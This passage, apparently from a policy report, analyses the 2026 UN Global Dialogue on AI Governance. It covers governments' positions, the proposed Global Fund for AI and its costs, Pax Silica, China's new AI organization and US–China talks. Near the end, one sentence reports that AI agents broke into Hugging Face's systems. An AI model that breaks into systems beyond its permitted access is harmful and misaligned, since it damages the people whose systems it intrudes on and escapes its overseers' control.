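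Strickland did not repeat the charge that the UN was exceeding its mandate, or mention the UN, the Panel or the Dialogue. The Assembly's President, Annalena Baerbock, had replied to that charge the day before without naming the country behind it. Baerbock said the UN Charter commits members to cooperate on international economic and social problems, and that AI is one of them.

Most of Strickland's speech was about AI adoption. She said people would see AI's benefits only if its use became widespread, and governments could help by using it themselves and building public trust. Like Kratsios in New Delhi, she promoted a national framework, which the administration is working on with Congress. She also said the administration hoped that spreading American AI technology to partner countries would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy", which does not require a UN forum.

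On security, she argued that companies know better than government what their systems can do and where development is heading. She concluded that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was flexible enough to deal with new threats.

The Panel had described the same gap in knowledge a day earlier and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. Ressa told companies that they held far more evidence than anyone outside could see, and one working group called the lack of independent auditing a critical bottleneck. The Panel's conclusion is stronger, because voluntary cooperation can move faster than legislation but lets companies decide how much outsiders find out.

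Strickland's microphone shut off as she was inviting other countries to join the United States. Aneja and Gupta later wrote about the "absence of the United States" and described the country as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. The United Nations transcript shows that the United States was not absent, but "peripheral" seems fair.

A US cabinet secretary's attendance would have given the meeting more prestige, and perhaps a chance to discuss common standards for the most advanced models with the country whose companies build many of them. But the secretary would have had only three minutes to speak, and there was no agreement to sign.

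### What Europe, China and the developing countries wanted

Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's department for digital policy, spoke for the EU and its member states. He presented the EU's AI law as experience to share and did not ask others to copy it. The EU wanted discussions to start from the Panel's evidence and hoped for a lasting commitment that AI should benefit everyone. In its written statement, published by the EEAS, the EU also warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technological advances at any cost.

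China's minister of industry and information technology called the UN the "primary channel" for governing AI worldwide. He said all countries had an equal right to develop and benefit from AI, and that openly available Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had made it much cheaper to adopt. China also offered to work through the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for that group, urged states not to impose unilateral economic measures that violate international law. She named no country, but American limits on chip exports are the obvious example.

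Uruguay's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China, which sees AI as "first and foremost a development issue". She asked governments to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, to put voluntary financing into practice, and to use the Dialogue to connect discussion with implementation. Her time ran out during a fourth request, for better coordination within the UN. In the part she delivered, she did not explicitly repeat the group's 2025 demand for a clear outcome from the Dialogue, though her mention of "practical outcomes" may have been a softer way of making it.

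A few governments wanted more than discussion. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and called for rules that people could audit and enforce. Luxembourg's prime minister was ready for binding international rules where voluntary principles fail, but his example was military AI, which lies outside the Dialogue's mandate. India's minister called the Dialogue a "deciding forum", although it has no decision-making power.

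Many governments, however, did not want a single set of rules. Indonesia's minister asked for "interoperability, not uniformity", Kenya's said nearly the same, and Costa Rica's insisted that interoperability must not require countries to adopt the same laws. The Dutch minister also ruled out a single global rulebook. These governments accept international cooperation, unlike Kratsios, but share his wish to keep lawmaking at home. Even with US support, the Dialogue would probably not have moved towards a common law on AI.

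### Four areas of convergence, and what they require

The Co-Chairs promised to reflect both agreement and disagreement in their summary. No government negotiated the summary or has to follow it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence", which are presented as something "the Co-Chairs observed". This wording is accurate, and it also means a government can disown any of the four without breaking a promise.

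The Co-Chairs began by saying that AI could advance development and innovation if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity instead of merely gaining access. Any government could claim to be doing this already. The point about capacity is the most useful part, because it means that buying chatbot subscriptions is not enough for an AI strategy. The software in India's eye-screening project, for example, would have achieved little without the clinics. But the text contains no measure of capacity, so nobody can show that a government has failed to build it.

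On the divides between countries, the Co-Chairs called sustained investment and cooperation "essential", but they did not say who should invest, how much or by when. A rich government can agree with them and leave its aid budget unchanged. Malawi's minister had described the problem more concretely, saying that his country lacks reliable energy, affordable data and people with digital skills, yet others expect it to meet the same high standards as everyone else.

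Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle", from a system's design to its use. This wording requires officials only to consider a right, so they can still decide against it. Most governments already have stronger duties under the human rights treaties they have joined.

Guterres had offered something much easier to check when he opened the meeting. Under his proposed AI Child Safety Pledge, companies would do three things:

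- test any system that children can reach for risks specific to children, under independent oversight;
- prevent their AI from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images;
- make the system stop and connect a child in distress to a human who can help.

A parliament could turn each of these into law, and an inspector could check whether a company complied. Indonesia has already gone further than the summary would require. In 2025, before the Dialogue existed, its government adopted a regulation that delays children's access to high-risk platforms until the age of 16. Its minister said that platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts in five months under the regulation.

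The last of the four areas is international cooperation. The Co-Chairs wrote that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform", which is milder than the "primary channel" China wanted. This is the only area where their position clearly conflicts with a major government's stated policy, since Kratsios had said that AI governance "must be local". Most other governments could act on it by attending another meeting, but the United States would have to change its policy.

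Nobody had to approve the summary, so López and Tammsaar were free to name the proposals with the most support and list who opposed them. In the four areas, at least, they made little use of that freedom. They may, understandably, have wanted to protect a new forum from a quarrel in its first year, but the summary reads much like a text that 163 delegations had negotiated.

### Capacity or safety

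Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the written submissions, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The four areas barely reflect this disagreement. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly in the submissions.

This is probably because most UN members are developing countries, and many have few data centers or AI specialists. A ministry in such a country may see missing out on AI as the more immediate danger. Indonesia's minister described this priority as "capacity before compliance". Researchers and campaigners don't have to provide jobs or public services, so they can more easily put the risks first.

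Capacity and safety overlap more than the ranking suggests. Ressa told ministers that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems, and such a country needs capacity before it can have much safety. But "capacity" can mean a laboratory that tests models or a data center that runs them. A government that spends everything on the data center will still be unable to check the models it runs.

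Aneja and Gupta are more critical. They object that the Dialogue's organizers placed opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights, an order they say assumes that more AI is good for development. Their criticism of the organizers' framing is fair, but it applies less well to the governments that spoke. Costa Rica's minister said that access alone was not inclusion, and the minister from the Maldives warned that AI could deepen inequality if countries lacked the institutions to govern it.

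Safety received little attention in the summary's main conclusions, although it was one of the four themes in Geneva. Guterres had asked for common baselines and testing methods for the most advanced systems, and Tammsaar mentioned a "shared minimum baseline" in his closing speech. But the four areas that the UN Innovation Network posted do not include the words "safe" or "safety", and they address the theme mainly through a call for interoperable approaches. American reluctance may have contributed to this, but the governments' own ranking would have pushed the summary in the same direction.

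### A good start or more talk?

On a favorable view, the Dialogue gave every country a place in a discussion that a few rich states and companies had dominated, and everyone had the same scientific report to refer to. Tanner and colleagues summarize a private meeting on 23 July where several participants took a positive view of a mixed result. More than one thought that governments of the Global South had their first real opportunity to shape AI governance. Participants also valued the Panel's report for broadening the UN's focus beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

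As a modest practical result, UN agencies also launched an expanded online directory of their AI work, with a page where governments can look for training and fellowships. The December 2025 review of the information society had asked for this work to be mapped. The agencies found 623 capacity-building initiatives. Governments can now see that only 87 of them involved more than one UN body, which is awkward for an organization that wants to coordinate everyone else.

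Others at the July meeting found the Dialogue abstract and could not see what would follow. Aneja and Gupta, who made this criticism most fully, argued that researchers and affected communities have documented many of AI's harms for years, so another place to discuss them adds little unless someone acts. They also thought the speakers rarely named the companies and governments responsible. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-established harms, and to develop disclosure rules and enforceable limits for those harms. The Co-Chairs could make that separation without a new mandate, but only governments can enforce the limits. The South Centre (2026), an organization of developing countries, asked in its statement for financing and measurable progress.

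The Dialogue's inclusiveness also had limits. The day after it ended, the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry, co-hosted a discussion in Geneva with both Co-Chairs. Several civil society organizations there said they had no chance to take part, and described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". López acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Tammsaar accepted the criticism that not every government had been able to speak, and said the organizers had tried to fund travel for those who could not afford it.

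The Dialogue was a useful beginning, as the favorable assessment says, but the critics are right that it has produced little so far. A shared set of facts is worth having even if nobody acts on it immediately, and two days was too short to do much more. Still, the Co-Chairs had promised tangible outcomes, and the directory was a small one. In his closing speech, Tammsaar asked everyone to come to the second session in New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles. A few governments had already announced plans in Geneva. Germany's minister, for example, said his country would set up a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. But the resolution does not require any government to tell the next Dialogue whether it has done what it announced.

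## The proposed fund for AI capacity in developing countries

Capacity-building, the governments' first priority for the Dialogue, is probably the most expensive thing anyone has asked the UN to do about AI. The UN's main proposal to fund it is a Global Fund for AI, which would help the poorest countries obtain computing power, data, training and a national strategy. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for the fund. By early December there was no publicly known pledge or payment to it, and no sign that anyone had set it up.

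The fund matters because developing countries' support for the whole UN process was nearly conditional on help with AI capacity. No document states this condition, and the Group of 77 and China also wanted more say over AI for its own sake. But the group has linked capacity to the UN process from the start. In April 2024 Uganda, speaking for the group, said that without training and technology transfer, developing countries would struggle to reach the goals in the draft Global Digital Compact. In its written statement for Geneva, the Group of 77 argued that "governance alone is not enough" and that the Dialogue should be judged by whether more developing countries gained access to infrastructure, financing and technology. The four brokers could put these subjects in a text or on an agenda, but they could not compel anyone to fund them.

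### How the fund shrank in 2024

Before Donald Trump returned to office, states had a more definite promise to consider. The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) would have required the Secretary-General to establish a fund under his own authority, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. Contributions would be voluntary, and the fund would pay for data sets, training, AI projects for development, and enough computing power to run existing models on local data.

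The first reactions were cautious, according to an automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). The Biden administration's delegate praised the draft but wanted to strengthen existing UN bodies and avoid duplicating their work. Uganda, again speaking for the Group of 77 and China, cited the cost and the UN's shortage of cash, and said states should consider new bodies only if they filled a gap or reinforced existing arrangements. French-speaking countries asked for a different fund, to fight digital illiteracy.

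The final Compact did not include the instruction to create a fund or the $100 million. It asked the Secretary-General only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" and submit them to the General Assembly, as quoted on the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page. The UN marks this task as completed because he submitted a report.

It is not clear which governments removed the fund. The second Trump administration cannot have done it, since states adopted the Compact in September 2024, before it took office. The fund's removal meant that Spain and Costa Rica began their negotiation in 2025 with firm commitments to a panel and a dialogue, but only a request for ideas on funding.

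### The July 2025 proposal

In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), Guterres sorted countries into five tiers and argued that each needs a different kind of finance. The report is dated 2 July 2025, between the third and fourth revisions of the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
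|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | No workable strategy, few experts, unreliable power and internet | Aid, philanthropy and the country's own revenue |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, first pilot projects | Mostly the same as tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centers or clusters, some start-ups | A growing share from development banks and patient investors |
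| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, stable energy, skilled workers | Banks, public-private partnerships and investors |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies or institutes that train large models | Mainly private investment and loans |

The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Its main purpose would be to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years by giving each a national strategy and a "minimum irreducible" capacity in skills, computing, data and models. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Guterres did not give a cost per country, so it is hard to tell how he arrived at the funding target.

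He expected governments and philanthropic foundations to provide most of the money. Development banks could add loans, and companies might invest too. Independent technical panels would assess each proposal, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would then guide the spending. The fund would have an exit strategy for when it reached its goals. One of his models was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, ties payments to results and lets countries design their own programs.

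The report leaves open how many seats recipients would have on the committee. This would probably cause a dispute if the fund ever received money, because donors usually want some control over how their money is used, and the Group of 77 insisted in May 2026 that capacity-building must be "demand-driven, country-led".

Guterres also suggested less common ways to raise money, which look weaker than the basic design. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The precedent he cited is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years, and the ticket charge is mandatory for passengers, while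 the platforms' donations would be voluntary.

Bonds could raise money sooner, as they have for vaccines. But investors buy vaccine bonds because governments have made legally binding pledges to repay them over 10 to 20 years, and a fund without such pledges would have nothing to borrow against. In a debt swap, a creditor would cancel part of a poor country's debt if that country spent an equivalent sum on AI. This might work for some countries, though their governments might reasonably prefer to spend the savings on clinics.

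### No known pledges or payments

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, the top of his own range. In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, he described that sum as "less than one percent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", which is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. He also said the General Assembly had encouraged the appeal, although in the Compact it had asked only for options. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quoted his warning that AI's future should not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires", but the fund would need money from billionaires, or at least from their foundations.

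The appeal had little visible effect on the Dialogue. In April the Group of 77 complained that the fund seemed to be missing from the Co-Chairs' plan for Geneva, and asked whether governments and companies would have a chance to make pledges there. In July South Centre (2026) was still asking governments to establish the "proposed" fund. The Group of 77's Geneva statement no longer mentioned the fund by name, though it still asked for voluntary financing. The group may have lowered its hopes, or it may have cared more about getting money than about which institution handled it.

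Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's General Debate that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Even so, there is no known Assembly decision to create the fund, which appears to have received no pledges or payments.

The UN has had more success with contributions other than cash. At a conference in China in July, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building (Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026)). In his 2025 report, he had envisaged using such a network to coordinate national centers and in-kind help. This could be useful, but training does not cover running costs such as a university's electricity.

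In September the UN also launched an online tool that helps governments write a national AI strategy and estimate its cost. Lesotho, the first country to use it, is starting with the question of how to get computing power with limited energy and water, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026). The tool may help Lesotho prepare a good funding request, but the UN has no fund large enough to meet it.

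The UN's existing fund for digital projects had total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, more than two years after its launch, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Nine governments and three private organizations had contributed. Guterres's target is about 350 times as large, and almost as large as the UN's entire regular budget, which is short of cash.

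American hostility to the UN makes a US contribution very unlikely, but it does not explain why nobody else has pledged. Germany, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all gave to the smaller fund, and Washington cannot stop them from giving to a larger one. With 20 donors, each would need to give $150 million. That is possible for a rich country but difficult when several are cutting aid. The first donor would also risk paying into a fund that nobody else joined.

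### What would the money buy?

Most of the countries in tiers 0 and 1 probably belong to three UN categories: least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. Together these have 92 members. Guterres expected the minimum capacity to be similar in size everywhere at first, so an equal split is a fair starting point.

Suppose each country buys a modest cluster of 128 high-end AI chips in 16 servers. Prices vary widely, but at an assumed $400,000 per server, including networking, the cluster costs $6.4 million. If electricity, repairs and staff add 15% of that each year, the total over four years is about $10.2 million. The table shows what would remain for training, data and everything else, ignoring the fund's administrative costs.

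| Size of fund | Share for each of 92 countries | Left after the cluster | Share for each of 46 countries | Left after the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, as in the 2024 draft | $1.1 million | Not enough | $2.2 million | Not enough |
| $1 billion | $10.9 million | $0.6 million | $21.7 million | $11.5 million |
| $3 billion | $32.6 million | $22.4 million | $65.2 million | $55.0 million |

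At the low end of Guterres's range, $1 billion for 92 countries, each country could run a small cluster and afford almost nothing else. At the high end, $3 billion, each could also train people and collect data for several years. With either amount, a country could adapt existing models and run them for hospitals, schools or ministries, but it could not train a model to compete with the leading ones.

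Many countries would be wise to buy less hardware. Guterres recommended that countries in the lowest tiers start with a little local computing and rent the rest from cloud companies. Small neighboring countries could also share computing. In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposed that the Dialogue produce a framework linking regional hubs, shared computing and multilingual data, with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. The Geneva meeting did not produce one.

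### Could banks, companies or open models do better?

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a larger plan than the Global Fund, at least in its stated goals. Their AI 10 Billion Initiative aims to mobilize up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs in Africa by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). Whitehead (2026) reported in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the initiative moved towards implementation in October, starting with five countries. The bank already lends to African governments and knows how to finance power lines and data centers, while the UN would have to find much of that expertise elsewhere.

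"Mobilize" usually covers loans and private investment as well as grants, so the $10 billion is not comparable with the $3 billion Guterres wants to give away. The jobs target works out at $250 per job, which seems far too optimistic. Investors also want a return, and Guterres's report describes private finance as extremely hard to get in tiers 0 and 1. A regional bank also leaves out other regions, and 48 of the 92 vulnerable countries are outside Africa.

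Announcements of this kind also have a poor record. An African summit resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and Guterres's report warned that several such plans had no clear source of money. (The same is true of his own.)

Technology companies can act faster than the UN. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, organizers announced 1.5 million hours of computing on AI chips for 130 African innovators, through partnerships with Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and the Italian supercomputing center Cineca (Embassy of Italy in Nairobi, 2026). That equals about 170 chips running for a year, more than the cluster in the example could supply in the same time. Each innovator would get about 11,500 hours on average, or one chip for 16 months, which is far better for a start-up testing an idea than waiting for the UN.

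AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argued that companies were already investing and needed supportive government policies to reach more people. This is reasonable where there are customers, but companies have less reason to pay for a regulator's training or a data set in a language with few speakers. A country that builds its public services on donated cloud time may also have no affordable alternative when the donation ends.

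Anyone can download the open models that China's minister praised in Geneva, so a poor country can avoid the enormous cost of training its own and can keep its copy even if a political dispute later cuts off access. A government that only wants a chatbot for its civil servants may need little more than one of these models and a rented server. But someone still has to provide the server, check the model for errors and bias, and adapt it to local languages. The fund in the 2024 draft would have paid for this kind of work. Free models would let a fund do more with its money, but they also weaken the case for spending most of it on hardware.

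A better design might be a smaller fund that gives grants only for what banks and companies tend to neglect, such as training for officials, local data, and running costs in tier 0 countries. With $100 million, ten countries could get $10 million each, nearly as much as each of 92 countries would get from $1 billion. Five middle powers could each contribute $20 million and show others what the money achieved. The Group of 77 would have to accept that most of its members would get nothing at first, which would be hard for such a large bloc.

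## Competing offers to the same states: Pax Silica, China's new organization and US–China talks

Developing countries had asked the UN process for computing power, money and training, but the UN could supply very little of any. The United States and China have far more to offer, and in the summer of 2026 both were recruiting partners outside the UN. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined the American partnership, Pax Silica, in late June, and Estonia became an observer. Eleven days later, El Salvador and Estonia opened the UN Dialogue in Geneva. Later in July, 29 countries signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. By the autumn, Washington and Beijing were discussing AI directly, without any of the countries that had brokered the UN process.

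A broker that joins an American partnership might become too dependent on American technology and goodwill to oppose Washington at the UN, or it might gain a way to talk to a government that has little interest in the UN. There isn't much evidence for either yet. The brokers' known behavior at the UN changed little after June, and both organizations have so far offered their members more plans than resources.

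### What Pax Silica's members agree to

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from mines and power stations to chip factories and ports. The first seven signatories of its declaration were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF.

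In the Government of Lithuania's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they want to cooperate on "strategic stacks", the layers of technology that AI needs, including energy, minerals, chips, data networks and the most advanced models. They also agree on the importance of coordinating against dumping and overcapacity, and of enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technology. The text never names China, but China is the obvious target. In return, members promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called the whole declaration non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

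Ten partners joined around the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. Tanner and colleagues put the new total at 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Totals vary because Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Some of the newcomers also matter at the UN. Germany is one of the Panel's three government donors, and the Netherlands led the broadest UN resolution on military AI with South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica.

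The European Commission signed for the EU, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), so Spain and Estonia are also connected to Pax Silica through the EU. The Commission had a mandate from the Council, according to Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026). Spain sits in the Council with the other national governments, so it had a chance to object.

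At the same summit, the United States and 34 other governments signed a separate text on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories support a "pro-growth regulatory environment", plan joint research, and will look for ways to export AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

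That summary is stronger than the statement itself, in which governments "support", "aim" and "seek" but do not promise to repeal or avoid any particular rule. Estonia signed it while remaining subject to the EU's AI law. The statement mentions neither the UN nor human rights, and a government can sign it and support the Panel without contradicting itself. It is more likely to affect priorities, because a ministry with a few AI officials has to decide whether they spend their time on export partnerships or on the Dialogue.

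In November a smaller group, made up of the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which expands the partnership from AI supply chains towards economic security in general. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories, and none of the four brokers is among them. The signatories proposed five working groups on subjects from innovation policy to technology security.

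The EU hesitated over this text. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on the Financial Times and Euronews, reported that some member states found the terms "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" too broad and feared that Washington could use them to press its partners into new restrictions on technology. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The Commission did not get authority to sign in time for the ceremony, but American officials expected it to sign that week, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

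### How much money is behind it?

In March 2026 the United States said it would put $250 million into an investment group for energy and mineral supply chains. Other participants would include Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, and the participants would together manage up to $1 trillion in assets, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). They haven't promised to spend that total on Pax Silica.

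According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the State Department announced that it intended to allocate the $250 million, but the records the article examined do not show how much Congress has approved or the department has spent.

The best-documented project is a customs system. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, a notice inviting grant applications, offered about $50 million, "pending availability of funds", for software that would check the origin and custody of chips, minerals and AI equipment in transit. AI would compare cargo data, X-ray images and photographs, and trusted shippers would get faster clearance. Panama would test the system first, and other countries might follow. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received a grant or started work.

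Only American companies, nonprofits and universities could apply. The U.S. State Department would approve every foreign participant and keep the right to use the resulting software. The notice lists Costa Rica among 21 priority countries and economies but leaves out El Salvador, Spain and Estonia. Split equally, the $50 million would fund about $2.4 million worth of work for each of the 21, and an American organization would receive the money. Faster customs processing might help Costa Rica attract investment, but it would not train regulators or give a university its own computers, which the Group of 77 had asked the UN process to support.

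Sympathetic observers of Pax Silica have doubts too. Bean, of the think tank ORF America, considers the partnership the best way to advance American technological leadership in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but found "few tangible outcomes" after the June summit, one of which was a project with Stanford University to develop AI training. Bean warns that the strategy will fail if partners see no clear benefits. At the private meeting in July that Tanner and colleagues summarized, several participants could not tell what the partnership had to offer, because it had published no framework or roadmap. Others thought the funding was too small for the partnership's ambitions, though more would probably come from money that Congress had set aside for the chip industry.

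Still, Pax Silica could plausibly raise more money. Its members include rich governments, and the planned investment group would bring in money from large investors, outside government budgets, while the UN's proposed fund depends mostly on donations. But investors will favor countries where they expect a return, and few of those are among the poorest.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

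China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. At the next Shanghai conference, a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, Tanner and colleagues report. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials say it will help countries build their own AI capacity and narrow an "intelligence gap", and contrast it with exclusive clubs.

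China's offer is much closer than Pax Silica to what the developing countries wanted from the UN. If its new organization delivered computing power and training, the Dialogue would have trouble keeping their attention. The organization would also give China more control than it has at the UN, where it is one of 193 members.

China's position is therefore a little awkward. At the UN in September 2025, it argued that every nation should have a seat so that AI governance did not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", CSIS reported. In Geneva, its minister called the UN the primary channel for governing AI. Yet China's new organization in Shanghai is a second, much smaller channel. China can answer that the UN would handle governance and Shanghai would handle practical cooperation, but the two would still overlap on capacity-building, the governments' first priority for the Dialogue.

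For now the overlap is mostly theoretical. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July meeting described the organization as closer to an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. It had few high-level signatories, few African ones and none from the West. The small number from Africa is a serious weakness for a body meant to close the AI gap, since many of the countries with the least capacity are there. Some at the meeting suggested that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Governments can download those models without joining the organization, which makes membership less valuable.

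Neither organization seems to require exclusive membership, since Singapore and Kazakhstan reportedly belong to both. But a broker might find dual membership harder than they do. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by criticizing "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, and American officials would probably also be unhappy if a new partner joined China's organization.

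### Talks between Washington and Beijing

*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

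Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

A year earlier, El Salvador and five other states had sponsored the Assembly resolution on human control over nuclear weapons, and the United States had voted against it. By Bessent's account, the American government now seemed ready to accept China's oral statement of a similar principle. Evidently, the United States can object to global governance and still discuss limits on AI with a rival. It can be outvoted at the UN, but bilateral talks can't produce an agreement without its consent, and it can leave them at any time.

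The US–China talks have advantages that Spain or Costa Rica could not match. The two countries have about nine-tenths of the computing power the Panel measured, and their officials could call each other within minutes of a dangerous incident, which an annual meeting of 163 delegations cannot do. If the two governments settled even a few narrow questions, the UN might also benefit. In July, participants in the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the two powers cooperated on specific issues, such as the response to incidents involving openly downloadable models.

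Other countries have no such access to the talks. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the Panel made its analysis public. American and Chinese officials who discuss an incident privately have no duty to tell the government of Costa Rica or El Salvador, even if the software involved runs in that country's hospitals. The brokers can offer these governments a place to ask questions, but they cannot guarantee that either power will answer.

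### Where the four brokers stand

The table compares the brokers' outside commitments in early December 2026. "Not known" means there is no known sign that the country signed.

| Arrangement | Spain | Costa Rica | El Salvador | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | Not in its own name; the EU signed | Signed in June 2026 | Signed in June 2026 | Observer since 25 June 2026; the EU signed |
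| Joint statement on AI, June 2026 | Not known | Probably signed, as a new member at the summit | Probably signed, as a new member at the summit | Signed |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Not among the first ten | Not among the first ten | Not among the first ten | Not among the first ten |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Did not sign | Not known | Not known | Did not sign |
| US–China talks on AI | No part | No part | No part | No part |

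El Salvador and Estonia presented their decisions as chances to develop their own technology. El Salvador's ambassador, Milena Mayorga, called the agreement a historic step in international collaboration on AI (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador Strengthens Global AI Leadership Through Strategic PaxSilica Alliance*, 2026). Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that a digital nation "must keep pace" with a new era in the world economy. He also said that Estonia was "involved in shaping the decisions" (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026), but did not mention the Dialogue that Estonia would co-chair ten days later.

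Spain has kept more distance. Spain in English's *Sánchez* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez declined to join Trump's Board of Peace, a body for supervising ceasefires and reconstruction, citing Spain's commitment to the UN system. A month later, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) presented a roadmap for "digital sovereignty", or relying less on foreign technology. Bean describes digital sovereignty as a "trap" that the United States wants its partners to avoid.

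In May, Spain chose to cooperate on chips through a network at the OECD. It contributed €60,000, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Spain strengthens international cooperation on semiconductors with a contribution to the OECD* (2026). That is a very small sum for a strategic industry, so it is weak evidence of Spain's position. The network exchanges information about supply chains and does not require Spain to take sides against China.

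### Does membership make a broker dependent?

Pax Silica could in principle make its members dependent on the United States. It promises access to American technology, and a government that builds its hospitals, tax office and schools on that technology will find it expensive to switch. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some observers in India's debate saw the partnership as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Costa Rica and El Salvador would have far less to bargain with than India if Washington threatened to cut them off.

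In 2026 the US government held up the release of Fable 5, an advanced model from the American company Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that by July many signatories of Pax Silica were seeking reassurance that they would keep their access to leading American models. Joining therefore does not guarantee access, and a government unsure of its access might avoid annoying the United States at the UN.

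The earliest members of Pax Silica, where any effect of membership should have appeared first, did not join the United States in voting against the Panel's experts. When the Assembly voted on 12 February 2026, Pax Silica had nine signatories: the seven founders plus Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which had joined in January. Of these, only the United States voted no, and none abstained. Japan later made a contribution to support the Panel's work, and the United Kingdom praised it in Geneva.

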